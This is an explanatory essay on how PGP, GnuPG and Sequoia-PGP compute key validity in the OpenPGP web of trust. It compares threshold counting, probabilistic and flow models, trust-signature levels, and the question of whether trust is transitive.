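In the formula L = c/C + m/M, c is the number of certifications from fully trusted introducers with valid keys, and m is the number from marginally trusted introducers with valid keys. C and M are the numbers needed of each kind. A key is fully valid if L is at least 1, marginally valid if L is between 0 and 1, and invalid if L is 0. With PGP's defaults, C = 1 and M = 2, so one marginal certification gives L = 1/2 and two give L = 1.

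GnuPG's code checks whether either the full count has reached C or the marginal count has reached M, rather than calculating this sum. With the default settings, the two methods give the same result, because a single full certification already gives L = 1, and without one only the marginal count matters.

The methods differ when a cautious user raises C. Suppose Alice sets C = 2 and M = 3, and Blake's key has one full certification and two marginal ones. The formula gives L = 1/2 + 2/3, or about 1.17, so the key is fully valid. GnuPG requires either two full certifications or three marginal ones, so it treats the key as only marginally valid. Alice might reasonably think that two marginally trusted introducers could replace the missing fully trusted one, but GnuPG doesn't let her set that rule.

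Jonczy and colleagues call the formula a more general definition of validity. However, the main rules in their paper test the two counts separately, as GnuPG does, so the formula and the rules give different results in this case too.

### The handbook's example

The handbook works through an example with seven people, in which two marginal certifications are enough and the limit is three steps. These are not GnuPG's defaults. Chloe, the attacker in earlier examples, is honest in this one. The certifications are as follows:

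- Alice has signed Blake's and Dharma's keys.
- Blake has signed Chloe's key.
- Dharma has signed Chloe's and Francis's keys.
- Chloe has signed Francis's and Elena's keys.
- Elena has signed Geoff's key.

Blake's and Dharma's keys are always fully valid because Alice signed them. The table shows the validity of the other four keys under five sets of ratings. The last column shows the results for the same ratings under GnuPG's default settings.

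| Alice's ratings | Fully valid | Marginally valid | With three marginals and five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dharma full | Chloe, Francis | None | No change |
| Blake and Dharma marginal | Chloe | Francis | Chloe drops to marginal |
| Chloe and Dharma marginal | None | Chloe, Francis | No change |
| Blake, Chloe and Dharma marginal | Chloe, Francis | Elena | Chloe and Francis drop to marginal, and Elena gets nothing |
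| Blake, Chloe and Elena full | Chloe, Elena, Francis | None | Geoff also becomes fully valid |

When Alice fully trusts only Dharma, Dharma's signature is enough to make both keys she signed valid. Chloe's key is valid and has signed Elena's, but that signature doesn't count towards the validity of Elena's key because Alice has not rated Chloe as an introducer.

If Blake and Dharma are marginally trusted instead, Chloe's key has two certifications that count, so it becomes fully valid. Francis's key has only one, from Dharma, so it is marginally valid.

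If Alice moves her marginal trust from Blake to Chloe, Francis's key does not gain validity, even though both people who signed it now have a trust rating. Only Dharma's certification now supports Chloe's own key, so that key is marginally valid and Chloe's certification of Francis's key does not count.

Restoring Blake's marginal rating solves the problem, although he never signed Francis's key. His certification makes Chloe's key fully valid in the second round. In the third round, Chloe's certification joins Dharma's on Francis's key, and Elena's key gets its first one. This one rating therefore changes the validity of three keys, only one of which Blake signed.

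In the last case, full trust in Blake, Chloe and Elena validates everyone's key except Geoff's, which is four steps from Alice's. The handbook's table omits Dharma's key from the fully valid keys in this row, apparently by mistake, since her key is always fully valid according to the text.

The step limit is meant to guard against long chains, which depend on more introducers. A key five steps away depends on four, and a failure by any of them could make the result wrong. GnuPG does not lower validity gradually with each step. If Alice fully trusts every introducer along the way, a key five steps away is as valid as one two steps away, but a key six steps away is not treated as valid. GnuPG's handbook recommends several short paths to users who want a strong guarantee, but warns that they will have to sign more keys themselves.

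### What a threshold assumes

A count can't show how much a certification is worth as evidence. For that, Alice would need to know how much likelier David is to certify a true binding than a false one. If he certifies 80 percent of the genuine keys people show him and 8 percent of the false ones, the ratio is ten. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, says to multiply the odds by this ratio:

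odds after = odds before × ratio for each certification

Suppose Alice finds a key in Blake's name on a key server. Before looking at the certifications, she puts the odds that it is genuine at 1 to 9, a probability of 10 percent. Three people she trusts marginally have certified it. If each certification multiplies the odds by ten, they become 1,000 to 9, and the key is about 99 percent likely to be genuine. If each only doubles the odds, they become 8 to 9, a probability of about 47 percent.

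| Ratio for each introducer | After two certifications | After three certifications |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 99% |
| 2 | 31% | 47% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The last row represents people who certify false keys as readily as true ones, so their signatures don't change the odds. In all three rows, PGP would by default accept the key after two certifications, and GnuPG after three.

The threshold is therefore only as reliable as the trust ratings. The handbook defines a marginal introducer as someone who checks keys properly, and three such people could easily justify accepting a key. But its looser advice is to give marginal trust to everyone on the keyring except a few careful friends, and some of those people may have a ratio close to one.

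The default thresholds also don't depend on how doubtful the key was to begin with. If Blake has just handed Alice a printed fingerprint and she is only worried about a misprint, she hardly needs three more people to vouch for the key. For a key in the name of someone many attackers want to impersonate, the odds that it is genuine might be 1 to 999 before any certification. Three introducers, each with a likelihood ratio of ten, would raise the probability to only about 50 percent. Alice can raise the thresholds for her whole keyring, but the counting rule doesn't use what she knows about a particular key.

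PGP also counts only evidence in favour of a key. If David compares fingerprints with Blake and they don't match, he will refuse to sign the key. His refusal is valuable information, but Alice's program can't distinguish it from the far more common case in which he has never seen the key. Jonczy and colleagues list negative statements among the features that PGP lacks.

Extra evidence can count against a key. Josefsson (2025) gave the example of someone who proves their identity with one government document and then produces another with different details. Josefsson would then trust the identification less than if he had seen only the first document. Daniel Kahn Gillmor, to whom he was replying, agreed that this applies to conflicting claims about the same person, but knew of no web-of-trust program that took such conflicts into account.

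### Introducers who make the same mistake

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the introducers' mistakes are independent. If three introducers each wrongly certify a false key 10 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three will certify the same false key 0.1 percent of the time.

Now suppose that in 30 percent of cases all three rely on the same thing, such as a passport that Chloe may have forged. In those cases they are right or wrong together, and they are wrong 10 percent of the time. In the other 70 percent, they check independently. The chance that all three certify a false key is

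0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0307

or about 3 percent. That is roughly thirty times the figure for independent introducers, although each person makes exactly as many mistakes as before.

If the introducers always certify genuine keys, each has a ratio of ten, and three independent ones have a combined ratio of 1,000. The common cause reduces the combined ratio to about 33, so Alice's initial 10 percent rises to about 78 percent instead of 99 percent.

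Adding introducers helps little when they share the same common cause of error. Two would both be wrong about 3.7 percent of the time and ten would all be wrong 3 percent of the time, so GnuPG's requirement of a third reduces the risk only slightly. Alice would gain more from one introducer who checked the key in a different way.

*OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Walfield, 2022), a draft that sets out how Sequoia-PGP calculates validity, gives the example of two certifying authorities that both test a key by sending an email to the address on it. Anyone who can intercept the mail can deceive both. Walfield suggests that certifiers attach a machine-readable notation of how they checked the key, so that a program could limit how much any one method contributes to the key's validity.

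Signatures from different keys can also be dependent because one person may hold several keys. In *How to find and verify a trust path?*, Jägenstedt (2013) wanted GnuPG to show that an attacker would have to deceive at least n people. Jägenstedt proposed giving every key marginal trust and setting the threshold to n. Gillmor objected that one person could hold all n keys.

The introducers' own keys may also all depend on one person. In Goutte-Gattat's test, three marginally trusted people make the final key valid, but the program accepts their keys only because the same fully trusted person certified all three. If that person is dishonest, all three keys may be false. This gives that person no extra power, because Alice trusts them fully and they could have certified the final key directly. But anyone who sees three signatures and assumes that three people would have to be deceived for a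 false key to become valid will overestimate the evidence.

### When more evidence makes less difference

Jonczy and colleagues describe two keyrings that PGP seems to rank in the wrong order. In both, every chain from Alice to Blake passes through one fully trusted and one marginally trusted introducer.

The smaller keyring has two chains. In each, Alice has signed the key of a fully trusted introducer, that introducer has certified the key of a marginally trusted one, and the marginally trusted introducer has certified Blake's key. The fully trusted introducers' certifications make both marginally trusted introducers' keys valid. Blake's key then has two certifications from marginally trusted introducers, which is enough to make it valid under PGP's default rules.

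On the larger keyring, the order of each chain is reversed. Alice has signed the keys of the marginally trusted introducers, and each of them has certified the key of a different fully trusted introducer. Each fully trusted introducer's key therefore has only one marginal certification, which leaves it marginally valid. The program ignores these introducers' signatures on Blake's key and rejects the key, even if there are a hundred such chains.

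Suppose that a fully trusted introducer is reliable with probability 0.9 and a marginally trusted one with probability 0.5. Either kind of chain then works with probability 0.45. If the chains are independent, at least one of the two on the smaller keyring works about 70 percent of the time, and at least one of the ten on the larger keyring works 99.7 percent of the time. Yet PGP accepts the key on the smaller keyring, where the support is weaker.

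PGP counts an introducer's signature only if the introducer's key is valid, because Alice should not rely on Grace's judgment when the key may not be Grace's. But signatures from ten doubtful keys that all support the same binding are much better evidence than a signature from one, and PGP ignores each of them instead of combining them. Alice can fix this by checking and signing a few of the fully trusted introducers' keys herself, but introducers were supposed to save her that work.

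In GnuPG, extra support can lower a key's validity when the ratings come from trust signatures, in which one person vouches for another as an introducer. Gillmor (2025), in *GnuPG Web-of-Trust calculations based on trust-signatures don't add up (T7611)*, described a network in which Alice relied fully on one acquaintance, who fully vouched for a second introducer. That introducer had certified a key, which made the key fully valid. When Alice also began relying on another acquaintance, who had vouched for the same introducer only marginally, the key dropped to marginal validity, although nobody had withdrawn any support.

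The cause is that GnuPG stores only one trust value for the introducer. When two people have vouched for someone, the program uses the more recent rating, according to a comment in the code, because the programmer believed PGP worked that way. It does not combine the ratings or take the higher one. In the discussion of Gillmor's bug report, *WoT* (2025), Koch refused to change behaviour more than 25 years old. Heiko Schaefer, who had first alerted Gillmor to the problem, then tested an equivalent set of keys in PGP 6.5.8, which still reported complete validity. Gillmor had already found that the drop occurred even when all the signatures dated from the same second, so none was more recent.

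Schaefer's test covers only one old version of PGP, but it undermines the reason Koch gave. The case for letting a later judgment replace an earlier one is sensible when both come from the same person, but much weaker when they come from different people, because one acquaintance's lukewarm opinion does not cancel another's enthusiastic one.

### Probabilities instead of counts

Jonczy and colleagues built a version of GnuPG in which ratings are probabilities. It treats the keyring as a network whose parts may fail. A chain works if every introducer in it is reliable. The validity of Blake's key is the probability that at least one chain from Alice to Blake works.

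Their worked example has four introducers, B, C, F and G, between Alice (A) and the owner of key K. The ratings are 0.1 for B, 0.6 for C, 0.5 for F and 0.9 for G. Three chains matter, one through B and F, another through B and G, and the last through C and G. They overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some cases twice. It is easiest to consider G separately:

- If G is reliable, the key is valid as long as B or C is reliable too. The probability is 0.9 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.576.
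- If G is unreliable, both B and F must be reliable. The probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005.

The total is 0.581, which matches the paper's result. Under PGP's default rules, K is invalid because neither F nor G has a fully valid key.

Alice still has to decide whether 0.581 is good enough. The program accepts a key at 0.5 or above by default, but the paper's sample session uses 0.6 and rejects this one. A score at least lets her set a lower threshold for planning a party than for sending a secret document. The larger of the two puzzling keyrings also gets the higher score, as common sense suggests it should.

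These gains require more computation. The work of PGP's counting grows only in proportion to the size of the keyring, whereas an exact calculation of network reliability can take exponentially longer as the network grows. The modified GnuPG therefore estimates the answer by simulating the network, 1,000 times by default, and recording how often a chain works. The estimate varies by chance, so with 1,000 trials and a threshold of 0.6, a key whose true score was 0.581 would pass about one time in nine. Alice's program could reject a key on Monday and accept it on Tuesday with no new evidence.

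The program also accepts probabilities to six decimal places, which is far more precision than Alice's knowledge of David can support.

A more serious weakness is that many poor introducers can add up to apparent certainty. Levien (1996) had proposed a similar calculation ten years earlier, and found it encouraging that a closely connected group could produce highly trusted keys even if each link was weak. If k keys have all certified one another, with probability p for each, the result is very roughly 1 − (1 − p)^k, so ten keys at 50 percent give 99.9 percent.

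A result of 99.9 percent is reasonable if the ten keys belong to different people who checked independently, but the formula gives the same result if Chloe made all ten. Levien saw the need for a model that kept the benefit of close connections while resisting attack.

The example by Jonczy and colleagues is open to the same problem. It gives 0.1 to B, an introducer who would count as untrusted in PGP. If 22 people rated at 0.1, each with a valid key, certified the same key, its validity would reach 90 percent, while PGP would ignore all 22. Anyone using the probability model should therefore enter zero for people who sign carelessly, rather than a small number meant to express disapproval.

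### Evidence as a flow

Walfield's rule for Sequoia-PGP also replaces PGP's counts, but with the trust amounts that OpenPGP allows in trust signatures rather than with probabilities. The amounts run from 0 to 255, where 120 or more means full trust and 60 is the usual value for partial trust. Sequoia treats any amount above 120 as 120, and it also counts an ordinary certification, which has no amount, as 120.

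The program models the keyring as a network of pipes, with each certification's amount as the capacity of its pipe. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. If Alice gives David 60 and he certifies Blake's key at 120, the path from Alice to Blake carries 60. Adding more full links to the path would not lower this amount, whereas in the probability model every imperfect link lowers the result.

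To combine several paths, Sequoia computes the maximum flow, which is the most trust that can flow from Alice to the binding through all of them together. It finds one path, subtracts what that path uses, and repeats until no path remains. A total of 120 makes the binding fully valid, so two separate paths of 60 are enough.

In Sequoia, paths that pass through the same link share its capacity. Suppose Alice gives David a trust amount of 60, with permission to appoint other introducers, and David appoints two people who both certify Blake's key. Blake's key still gets only 60, because that is all that can pass from Alice to David. Sequoia's method therefore accounts for one kind of dependence that counting signatures misses.

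The rule also makes Blake's key fully valid on both puzzling keyrings. Each has two separate paths to the key, and a path through one full and one marginal introducer carries 60, whichever comes first.

GnuPG and Sequoia can reach different results from the same trust amounts. Sequoia PGP's *Support gpg's `--marginals-needed` option* explains that GnuPG ignores amounts below 60 and treats everything from 60 to 119 as marginal trust. Two introducers at 60 add up to 120, which is enough for Sequoia, but GnuPG requires three. Three introducers at 40 also add up to 120, but GnuPG ignores all of them. Someone who switches programs may therefore find that some keys have become valid and others no longer are, although the certifications are the same.

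Walfield calls the amounts a measure of evidence and refuses to call them probabilities, partly because he thinks people are bad at reasoning about probability. He may be right, but the draft does not show that people are better at choosing a number between 0 and 120.

His other reason is that a probability suits someone who makes occasional mistakes, but an adversary may make none and lie when lying benefits them. If Alice enters 0.99 for David because of his good record, that average is very little help in judging the next key he has a motive to falsify.

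This is a strong argument against treating David's past record as a probability for every future key, but it does not rule out probabilities altogether. Alice could form a separate estimate for each key and lower it whenever David had something to gain. The program by Jonczy and colleagues cannot record separate estimates, because it has one number for each introducer. Sequoia has much the same difficulty. If Alice gives David 120, his lie about Blake's key also counts for 120. She can limit his authority, for instance to addresses at a particular company, but the amount does not change with his motives.

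The flow rule limits the damage liars can do. Suppose that everyone else is honest and has not been deceived, and that the amounts leading to dishonest introducers total 60. Those introducers can coordinate their lies, invent any number of keys and certify one another as often as they like, but no more than 60 can flow through them, so they cannot make a false key fully valid.

The probability model has a similar limit, because a group of invented keys that depends on one introducer rated at 0.5 can never score above 0.5. But if two introducers with that rating agree to lie, the model gives their false key a score of 0.75. That probability is wrong because the two did not act independently. Sequoia would also accept the key as fully valid if each of the two had a trust amount of 60, since the amounts add up to 120.

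Walfield is therefore right not to present the result as a percentage, which would suggest that someone had measured how often such keys are genuine. But his rule also adds up separate paths as if they were independent, which he lists as one of its security concerns. Alice has to know whether her introducers are likely to make the same mistake or tell the same lie, and neither program can work that out from their signatures.

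## Vouching for another person's judgment

Even when a program counts the certifications, Alice still has to rate the introducers, and she can rate only people she knows something about. Hal Finney, a programmer who had discussed the trust model with Zimmermann during its development, thought many people misunderstood how much this restricts PGP users. He explained why in *PGP Web of Trust Misconceptions*, an essay he posted to a mailing list in March 1994.

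In Finney's example, he has certified A's key, A has certified B's, and so on through C and D to Joe's key. The chain is worthless to Finney unless he knows D, because each signer has stated only who owns the next key, and nobody has stated that D checks keys carefully before signing them.

Finney concluded that PGP users could write securely only to people they knew and people those people knew. This disappointed him, because research had suggested that about six steps of acquaintance separate any two people.

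### What passes along the chain

GnuPG follows chains of up to five certifications, which is compatible with Finney's limit of two steps because he was counting acquaintances. If he knows A, B, C and D and has rated them all as introducers, PGP can follow the signatures from one to the next and accept Joe's key. He needs to compare fingerprints only with A, but he still has to form his own opinion of all four people.

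The chain is useful when Alice knows someone's reputation but doesn't have a key she is sure is theirs. She already thinks highly of Grace, the notary, so if David certifies Grace's key, Alice's program can start counting Grace's certifications. If David certified a stranger's key, Alice would learn only the stranger's name.

*Re: reflecting on PGP, keyservers, and the Web of Trust* (2000), an anonymous message to a cryptography mailing list, says that the validity of bindings flows through the web but trust does not. Finney (2000) later called the "trust" in "web of trust" a misnomer for the same reason. *Modelling a Public-Key Infrastructure* (Maurer, 1996) states the point as a theorem. If nobody makes recommendations, Alice can establish that a key is Blake's only if she has checked it herself or has an unbroken chain of certifications and trusts everyone along it to certify keys.

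Finney proposed a new kind of signature, with which David could vouch for someone's care in signing keys as well as for their identity. He expected people to give these signatures only to those they knew well, because people often certified a key after only glancing at a stranger's driving licence. He predicted that without the new signatures, users would collect many ordinary ones, hoping a new correspondent would know one of the signers, or would turn to central services. One such service was just starting up and planned to sign a key for anyone who sent it a signed cheque.

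### Trust signatures

OpenPGP now has the kind of signature Finney wanted. It is called a trust signature, and it is a certification with two extra numbers, a level and an amount. Suppose David signs the key of Irene, whom Alice has never met. The table gives the meaning of each level in the standard by Wouters and colleagues.

| Level | What David asserts about Irene |
|---|---|
| 0 | This key is hers. An ordinary certification means the same. |
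| 1 | This key is hers, and she is a trusted introducer. |
| 2 | She can also appoint level 1 introducers, which makes her a meta-introducer. |
| n | She can issue trust signatures of level n − 1. |

Zimmermann and Callas number the levels differently, so the same number can mean different things in different accounts of PGP. The amount, usually 60 or 120, measures how far David trusts Irene in this role.

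One trust signature can lead a program to accept many keys. The Linux Foundation illustrates this with characters from *The Three Musketeers*. D'Artagnan signs the King's key at level 2, and his program then accepts the keys of nearly everyone at the French court. When his servant Planchet signs d'Artagnan's key at level 3, Planchet's program accepts almost the same set of keys, though Planchet has made a decision only about d'Artagnan.

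Unlike Alice's private rating of David, his trust signature on Irene's key normally travels with the key. Finney (1996), in *Transitive trust and MLM*, gave social reasons for keeping such opinions private. People might take offence if they learn that a friend does not trust them, or might feel pressure to declare trust in someone powerful. If Irene is David's manager, he may find it awkward not to give her a trust signature, and Alice cannot tell whether he gave it freely.

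OpenPGP partly solves this problem by letting a user mark any certification as local, so that the program deletes it before exporting the key. Alice can therefore make David a meta-introducer in private, since only her own program uses that certification. David cannot do the same for Irene, because a recommendation that stays on his computer doesn't help Alice. Maurer suggested that people could encrypt sensitive recommendations so that only chosen readers could see them.

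A trust signature usually covers both Irene's name and her judgment. Walfield describes another form, which he calls a delegation, in which David signs Irene's key without signing any user ID on it. This lets him vouch for the certifications that the key's owner makes without stating who the owner is. A delegation would suit an introducer like Nightjar, a pseudonymous novelist whose work David knows but whose legal name he doesn't.

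### How the levels run out

Alice's level for David also limits what David can grant to others. Walfield shows this with five keys, called alice, bob, carol, dave and ed. Each key's owner has signed the next key at level 2 with an amount of 120. The program could reject bob's signature on carol's key, because alice allowed him to appoint only level 1 introducers and he has tried to appoint a level 2 one. Instead, Sequoia reduces the excessive grant to the highest level that alice permits:

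permitted level = the smaller of (level written) and (previous permitted level − 1)

| Signature | Level written | Level alice permits | Result for alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| alice on bob | 2 | 2 | bob can certify keys and appoint introducers |
| bob on carol | 2 | 1 | carol can certify keys |
| carol on dave | 2 | 0 | dave's key is valid, but he is not an introducer |
| dave on ed | 2 | None | The program ignores this signature |

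Alice's program therefore accepts Dave's key but not Ed's. If Alice had signed Bob's key at level 3, every later limit would rise by one, and Ed's key would be valid.

With the same signatures, bob can validate keys further along the chain than alice can. His program starts the count from his key, so carol has level 2, dave has level 1, and ed's key is valid. Bob has met carol and chose her level himself, whereas alice is relying on his judgment. The rule lets bob record his full opinion of carol once, for everyone, and lets each reader decide how much of it to use.

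The level and the amount are independent. Someone signed at level 3 with an amount of 60 can extend a chain further than someone signed at level 2 with 120, but each chain through them carries half as much trust.

### Limits on which keys count

David may want to vouch for Irene's certifications of her colleagues but not of anyone else. He can attach a regular expression, a pattern that a program compares with text, to his trust signature. His signature then covers only her certifications of user IDs that match the pattern, such as those containing an address at her company.

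How the pattern should apply further along a chain is less obvious. In *Scoped trust (signatures)*, Gaspard (2018) gave an example in which a user trusts a certifying authority only for addresses at the authority's own domain. The authority appoints an employee, whose address is at that domain, to certify addresses at example.org, and the employee certifies one. On Gaspard's reading of the standard at the time, the user's program would accept this certification, so the user would be relying on the authority for a domain they hadn't agreed to. The user's pattern applied only to the employee's user ID, which matched, and the employee's certification had to match only the authority's pattern.

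Gaspard proposed that a key should be valid only if every pattern in the chain matched. Walfield's rules, published four years later, also reject the example.org address, because its user ID has to satisfy the limits on each signature leading to it. But they exempt the introducers in between, so a company can hire a firm with an address at another domain to check its employees' keys. The current standard still describes the pattern as a limit on signatures by the key that received the trust signature, much as Gaspard read it.

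A pattern limits how many people an introducer can mislead Alice about, but it doesn't make the introducer more honest about those people. A company restricted to its own domain could still certify a false key for an employee in order to read that employee's mail.

### From David's judgment to Irene's

Zimmermann was adamant, according to Finney's 1996 message, that "trust is not transitive". A relation is transitive if it always carries over from one pair to the next. "Greater than" is transitive, because if a is greater than b and b is greater than c, then a must be greater than c. Suppose that Alice trusts David to check keys, and David trusts Irene to check keys. It doesn't follow that Alice has reason to trust Irene. For that, she needs an argument with more premises:

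1. David checks keys well.
2. David can tell whether other people check keys well.
3. Irene checks keys well enough to satisfy David.
4. What satisfies David is good enough for Alice.

If all four are true, Irene checks keys well enough for Alice. Premise 1 is needed, even though the conclusion is about Irene, because Alice relies on David to tell her which key is Irene's. If he is bad at checking keys, he may attach a sound opinion of Irene to a key that Chloe made.

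| Premise | Who asserts it |
|---|---|
| 1. David checks keys well | Alice, by signing David's key at level 1 or above |
| 2. David can judge other introducers | Alice, by signing David's key at level 2 or above |
| 3. Irene satisfies David | David, by signing Irene's key at level 1 or above |
| 4. David's standard suits Alice | Nobody |

If Alice signs David's key only at level 1, her program uses his signature to establish which key is Irene's and ignores his opinion of Irene's judgment. With a level 3 signature, Alice would also be assuming that David can tell whether other people are good judges of introducers. Sequoia-PGP's documentation calls the level a "trust depth" and describes it as a way to attest to someone's good work. From level 2 upwards, however, that work is judging other people rather than checking keys.

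Premise 4 is easy to overlook because no field in a trust signature records it. Beth, Borcherding and Klein, in *Valuation of Trust in Open Networks* (1994), point out that someone who sends only unclassified messages will be deceived less often than someone who sends secrets. If David writes only about chess, nobody may ever have tried to deceive him with a false key. He can honestly report that every key Irene certified turned out to be genuine, but Alice, who sends documents that could get her fired, learns little from this about how Irene handles a determined attacker.

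In an example from Christianson's *Living in an Impossible World* (2013), Bob honestly recommends Carol's garage to Alice because Carol always gives his car excellent service. But Carol is attracted to Bob and has been taking special trouble over his car. Alice gets worse service, although Bob was right to trust Carol for himself.

This is less likely to happen with certifications, since an exported certification is the same for everyone who receives it. Irene can't check the fingerprint of Blake's key more carefully for David than for Alice. But she can choose which keys to lie about. If she has a grudge against someone Alice writes to but David doesn't, David's good experience with her is as poor a guide as Bob's was.

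### Why David's key must be valid first

David's recommendation is useless unless Alice can be sure that he made it. Maurer expresses this in two rules, here with David and Irene in place of his letters:

- If David's key is valid, Alice trusts him at level 1, and he has certified Irene's key, then Irene's key is valid.
- If David's key is valid, Alice trusts him at level i + 1, and he has recommended Irene at level i, then Alice trusts Irene at level i.

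Both rules begin with the validity of David's key, so Alice cannot use a recommendation to validate the key that signed it. Suppose she would trust Grace to recommend introducers but doesn't have Grace's key. She has Chloe's real key, which she checked in person. Chloe certifies a key in Grace's name and sends it to Alice with a statement, signed with that key, recommending Chloe as an introducer.

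If Alice believes the recommendation, she can rely on Chloe's certification that the key is Grace's, and the certification then shows that the recommendation is genuine. But Chloe could have made the key and written the recommendation without Grace's knowledge. The argument fails under Maurer's rules because neither step can come first. To rely on the certification, Alice must already trust Chloe, which depends on the recommendation, and to accept the recommendation, she must already have a valid key for Grace.

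His model also lets people issue certifications and recommendations separately. Grace can recommend Irene as an introducer without having seen her key, just as a referee can praise a surgeon without knowing the surgeon's phone number. Someone else can supply the key. In OpenPGP, by contrast, a trust signature is attached to a key, so Grace needs the correct key before she can recommend its owner.

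### Whether each level needs a new skill

Beth and colleagues distinguish direct trust from recommendation trust. Direct trust is the belief that someone can do a task. Recommendation trust is the belief that someone can tell whether others can do it and will be honest when recommending them. The tasks include identifying the owners of keys, keeping secrets and generating good keys, and trusting someone with one task is independent of trusting them with another. Premise 1 above is a case of direct trust and premise 2 of recommendation trust, both for identifying key owners. The computer scientist Audun Jøsang similarly distinguishes functional trust from referral trust.

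Terminology varies. *An Algebra for Assessing Trust in Certification Chains* (Jøsang, 1999) treats certifying a key as recommending it, so its "recommendation trustworthiness" covers what PGP calls owner trust.

Checking keys and judging the people who check them are different skills. To check keys, David needs to know about fingerprints and forged documents. To judge how reliably Irene checks them, he needs to know things like whether she skips steps when she is busy or finds it hard to refuse a friend.

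It is harder to decide whether judging judges is another new skill. Finney compared the problem to a maxim of multi-level marketing, in which salespeople also earn money from their recruits' sales. According to the maxim, success requires selling, teaching your recruits to sell, and teaching them to teach others to sell. He found it odd that the maxim stopped there. To pass trust along a chain, David has to check keys well, make sure that Irene does, make sure that she makes sure that the next person does, and so on.

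The model by Beth, Borcherding and Klein treats judging as a single skill. Alice gives David one recommendation value for each task, and she uses it whether he recommends someone who checks keys or someone who recommends others. Maurer's model gives each level of recommendation its own number, so Alice can trust David's choice of introducers but not his choice of meta-introducers.

The case for a single skill is reasonable from level 2 upwards. Someone who notices that Irene is careless about keys may well notice that she is careless about people. The methods are also similar, because at either level David can ask how Irene reached her decisions and check how they turned out.

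But the evidence becomes much scarcer at each level, so even if the skill stays the same, David may be guessing at the highest of the three. Suppose it takes 20 certifications with known outcomes to form a fair opinion of one introducer. To judge someone who chooses introducers, David would need to follow perhaps 20 of the introducers they chose, which requires 400 certifications. To judge someone who chooses those choosers, he would need 8,000. The numbers are invented, but any requirement of this kind grows by multiplication.

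*Dynamics, robustness and fragility of trust* (2008) describes a circular problem in choosing online merchants. People need to know which recommenders to trust before they choose a merchant, but they can judge a recommender only by trying some of the merchants recommended. Someone has to take a risk on a merchant to break the circle.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered the similar problem of how a novice could choose between two experts without understanding their subject. The novice can ask other experts about them or look at their credentials, but then needs some reason to rely on whoever gave the opinion or the credential. Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence, because novices can sometimes check a claim that they couldn't have worked out for themselves. Anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer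 predicted. Similarly, if Alice later meets Blake and compares fingerprints, she can find out whether Irene was right about his key without having judged Irene's methods.

Maurer assumes that trust at a higher level includes trust at the lower ones, though he calls this assumption intuitive rather than essential to his model. OpenPGP builds the same assumption into its levels. It can fail in ordinary life, since a good manager may hire excellent accountants but be bad with figures. Alice cannot use a trust signature to say that David chooses introducers well but checks keys badly. This matters less than it seems, because his recommendations reach her as signatures on keys, which are useful only if he has identified each key correctly.

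### How quickly trust weakens

Maurer thinks that trust "fades out very quickly" along a chain of recommendations, and that a reasonable system would use only a few levels. Beth and her colleagues give a formula for the loss. They begin with someone who has relied on Irene p times and has never had a bad experience. The value of this person's direct trust in her is

V = 1 − α^p

where α is a demanding standard of reliability, such as 0.99. V is roughly the probability that Irene meets this standard. It is 0 when there is no experience to go on, and each further success raises it by less than the one before.

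If Alice hears of this experience through a chain of recommenders, she multiplies their recommendation values together to get R. She then counts only that share of the p experiences:

V for Alice = 1 − α^(R × p) = 1 − (1 − V)^R

In an example from the paper, the two recommenders have values of 0.83 and 0.70, so their product, R, is 0.581. The last recommender's direct trust in the target is 0.9, which for α = 0.99 represents about 229 good experiences. Alice counts about 133 of them, which gives her a trust of 0.738 in the target.

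The next table applies the formula to longer chains, with direct trust of 0.9 at the far end and a value of 0.8 for each recommender.

| Recommenders between Alice and the evidence | Share of the evidence she counts | Her trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.84 |
| 2 | 64% | 0.77 |
| 3 | 51% | 0.69 |
| 4 | 41% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.53 |

In Sequoia, a chain of full trust signatures keeps the full trust amount of 120 until it reaches the limit set by the trust level, and beyond that it provides no trust. Alice therefore has to choose a level that ends the chain before the evidence becomes too weak.

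The recommendation values come from experience too. If p of the people David recommended have behaved well and n have behaved badly, his value is 1 − α^(p−n), or 0 if the failures are at least as numerous as the successes. With α = 0.99, a hundred successes give him 0.63, and adding 20 failures lowers this to 0.55. By contrast, one bad experience with Irene ends direct trust in her. Beth and colleagues defend the difference by arguing that a recommender whose choice turns out badly may not have lied, since his circumstances may only be unlike Alice's. Their recommendation value therefore tries to measure premise 4, the match between David's standard and Alice's.

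The formula assumes that Irene's reliability is fixed and that each experience tests it independently, so Walfield's objection about people who lie only when they gain from it applies here too. It also assumes that before any experience every degree of reliability is equally likely. Multiplying the recommenders' values assumes that two weak matches make a weaker one. Beth and her colleagues acknowledge that this can be wrong, because if David's standards differ from Alice's, and Irene's differ from David's, Irene's may still be the same as Alice's. They multiply anyway because the error is on the cautious side.

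Using a single value for David causes another problem in long chains. Alice may be confident in that value because she has tried introducers he chose, but the formula uses the same value when he chooses a meta-introducer. If his judgment is worse or untested at that level, her trust should fall faster than the table shows.

### Depending on people Alice never chose

In *Why isn't trust transitive?*, Christianson and Harbison (1997) object to any system in which one person can add to another's trust assumptions without their consent or even their knowledge. Christianson gives an example in a later paper. If trust passed along automatically and Alice trusted David, his decision to trust Chloe would make Alice trust her too, even though Alice knows Chloe is an attacker. If David kept his opinions to himself, Alice might not find out until too late.

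Some people use "trust" to mean something transitive. *Transitive Trust*, teaching material from Columbia University, states that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C, often without knowing it, and that the whole network is only as secure as its weakest link. Christianson would call much of this "reliance". If Alice relies on David for something, and David relies on Irene to get it done, then Alice relies on Irene whether she knows it or not.

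The two positions are compatible because the Columbia material describes who can harm Alice, while Zimmermann was describing whom she has reason to believe. The dangerous cases are those where Irene can harm Alice and Alice has no reason to believe her. These can arise in PGP without a trust signature. Suppose David certifies Blake's key because his program accepted it, and the program accepted it because of Irene. Alice sees only David's certification and cannot tell that Irene was involved. Maurer therefore advises people not to certify keys they have accepted only on other people's word, and Zimmermann's rule that introducers should have firsthand knowledge prevents the same problem.

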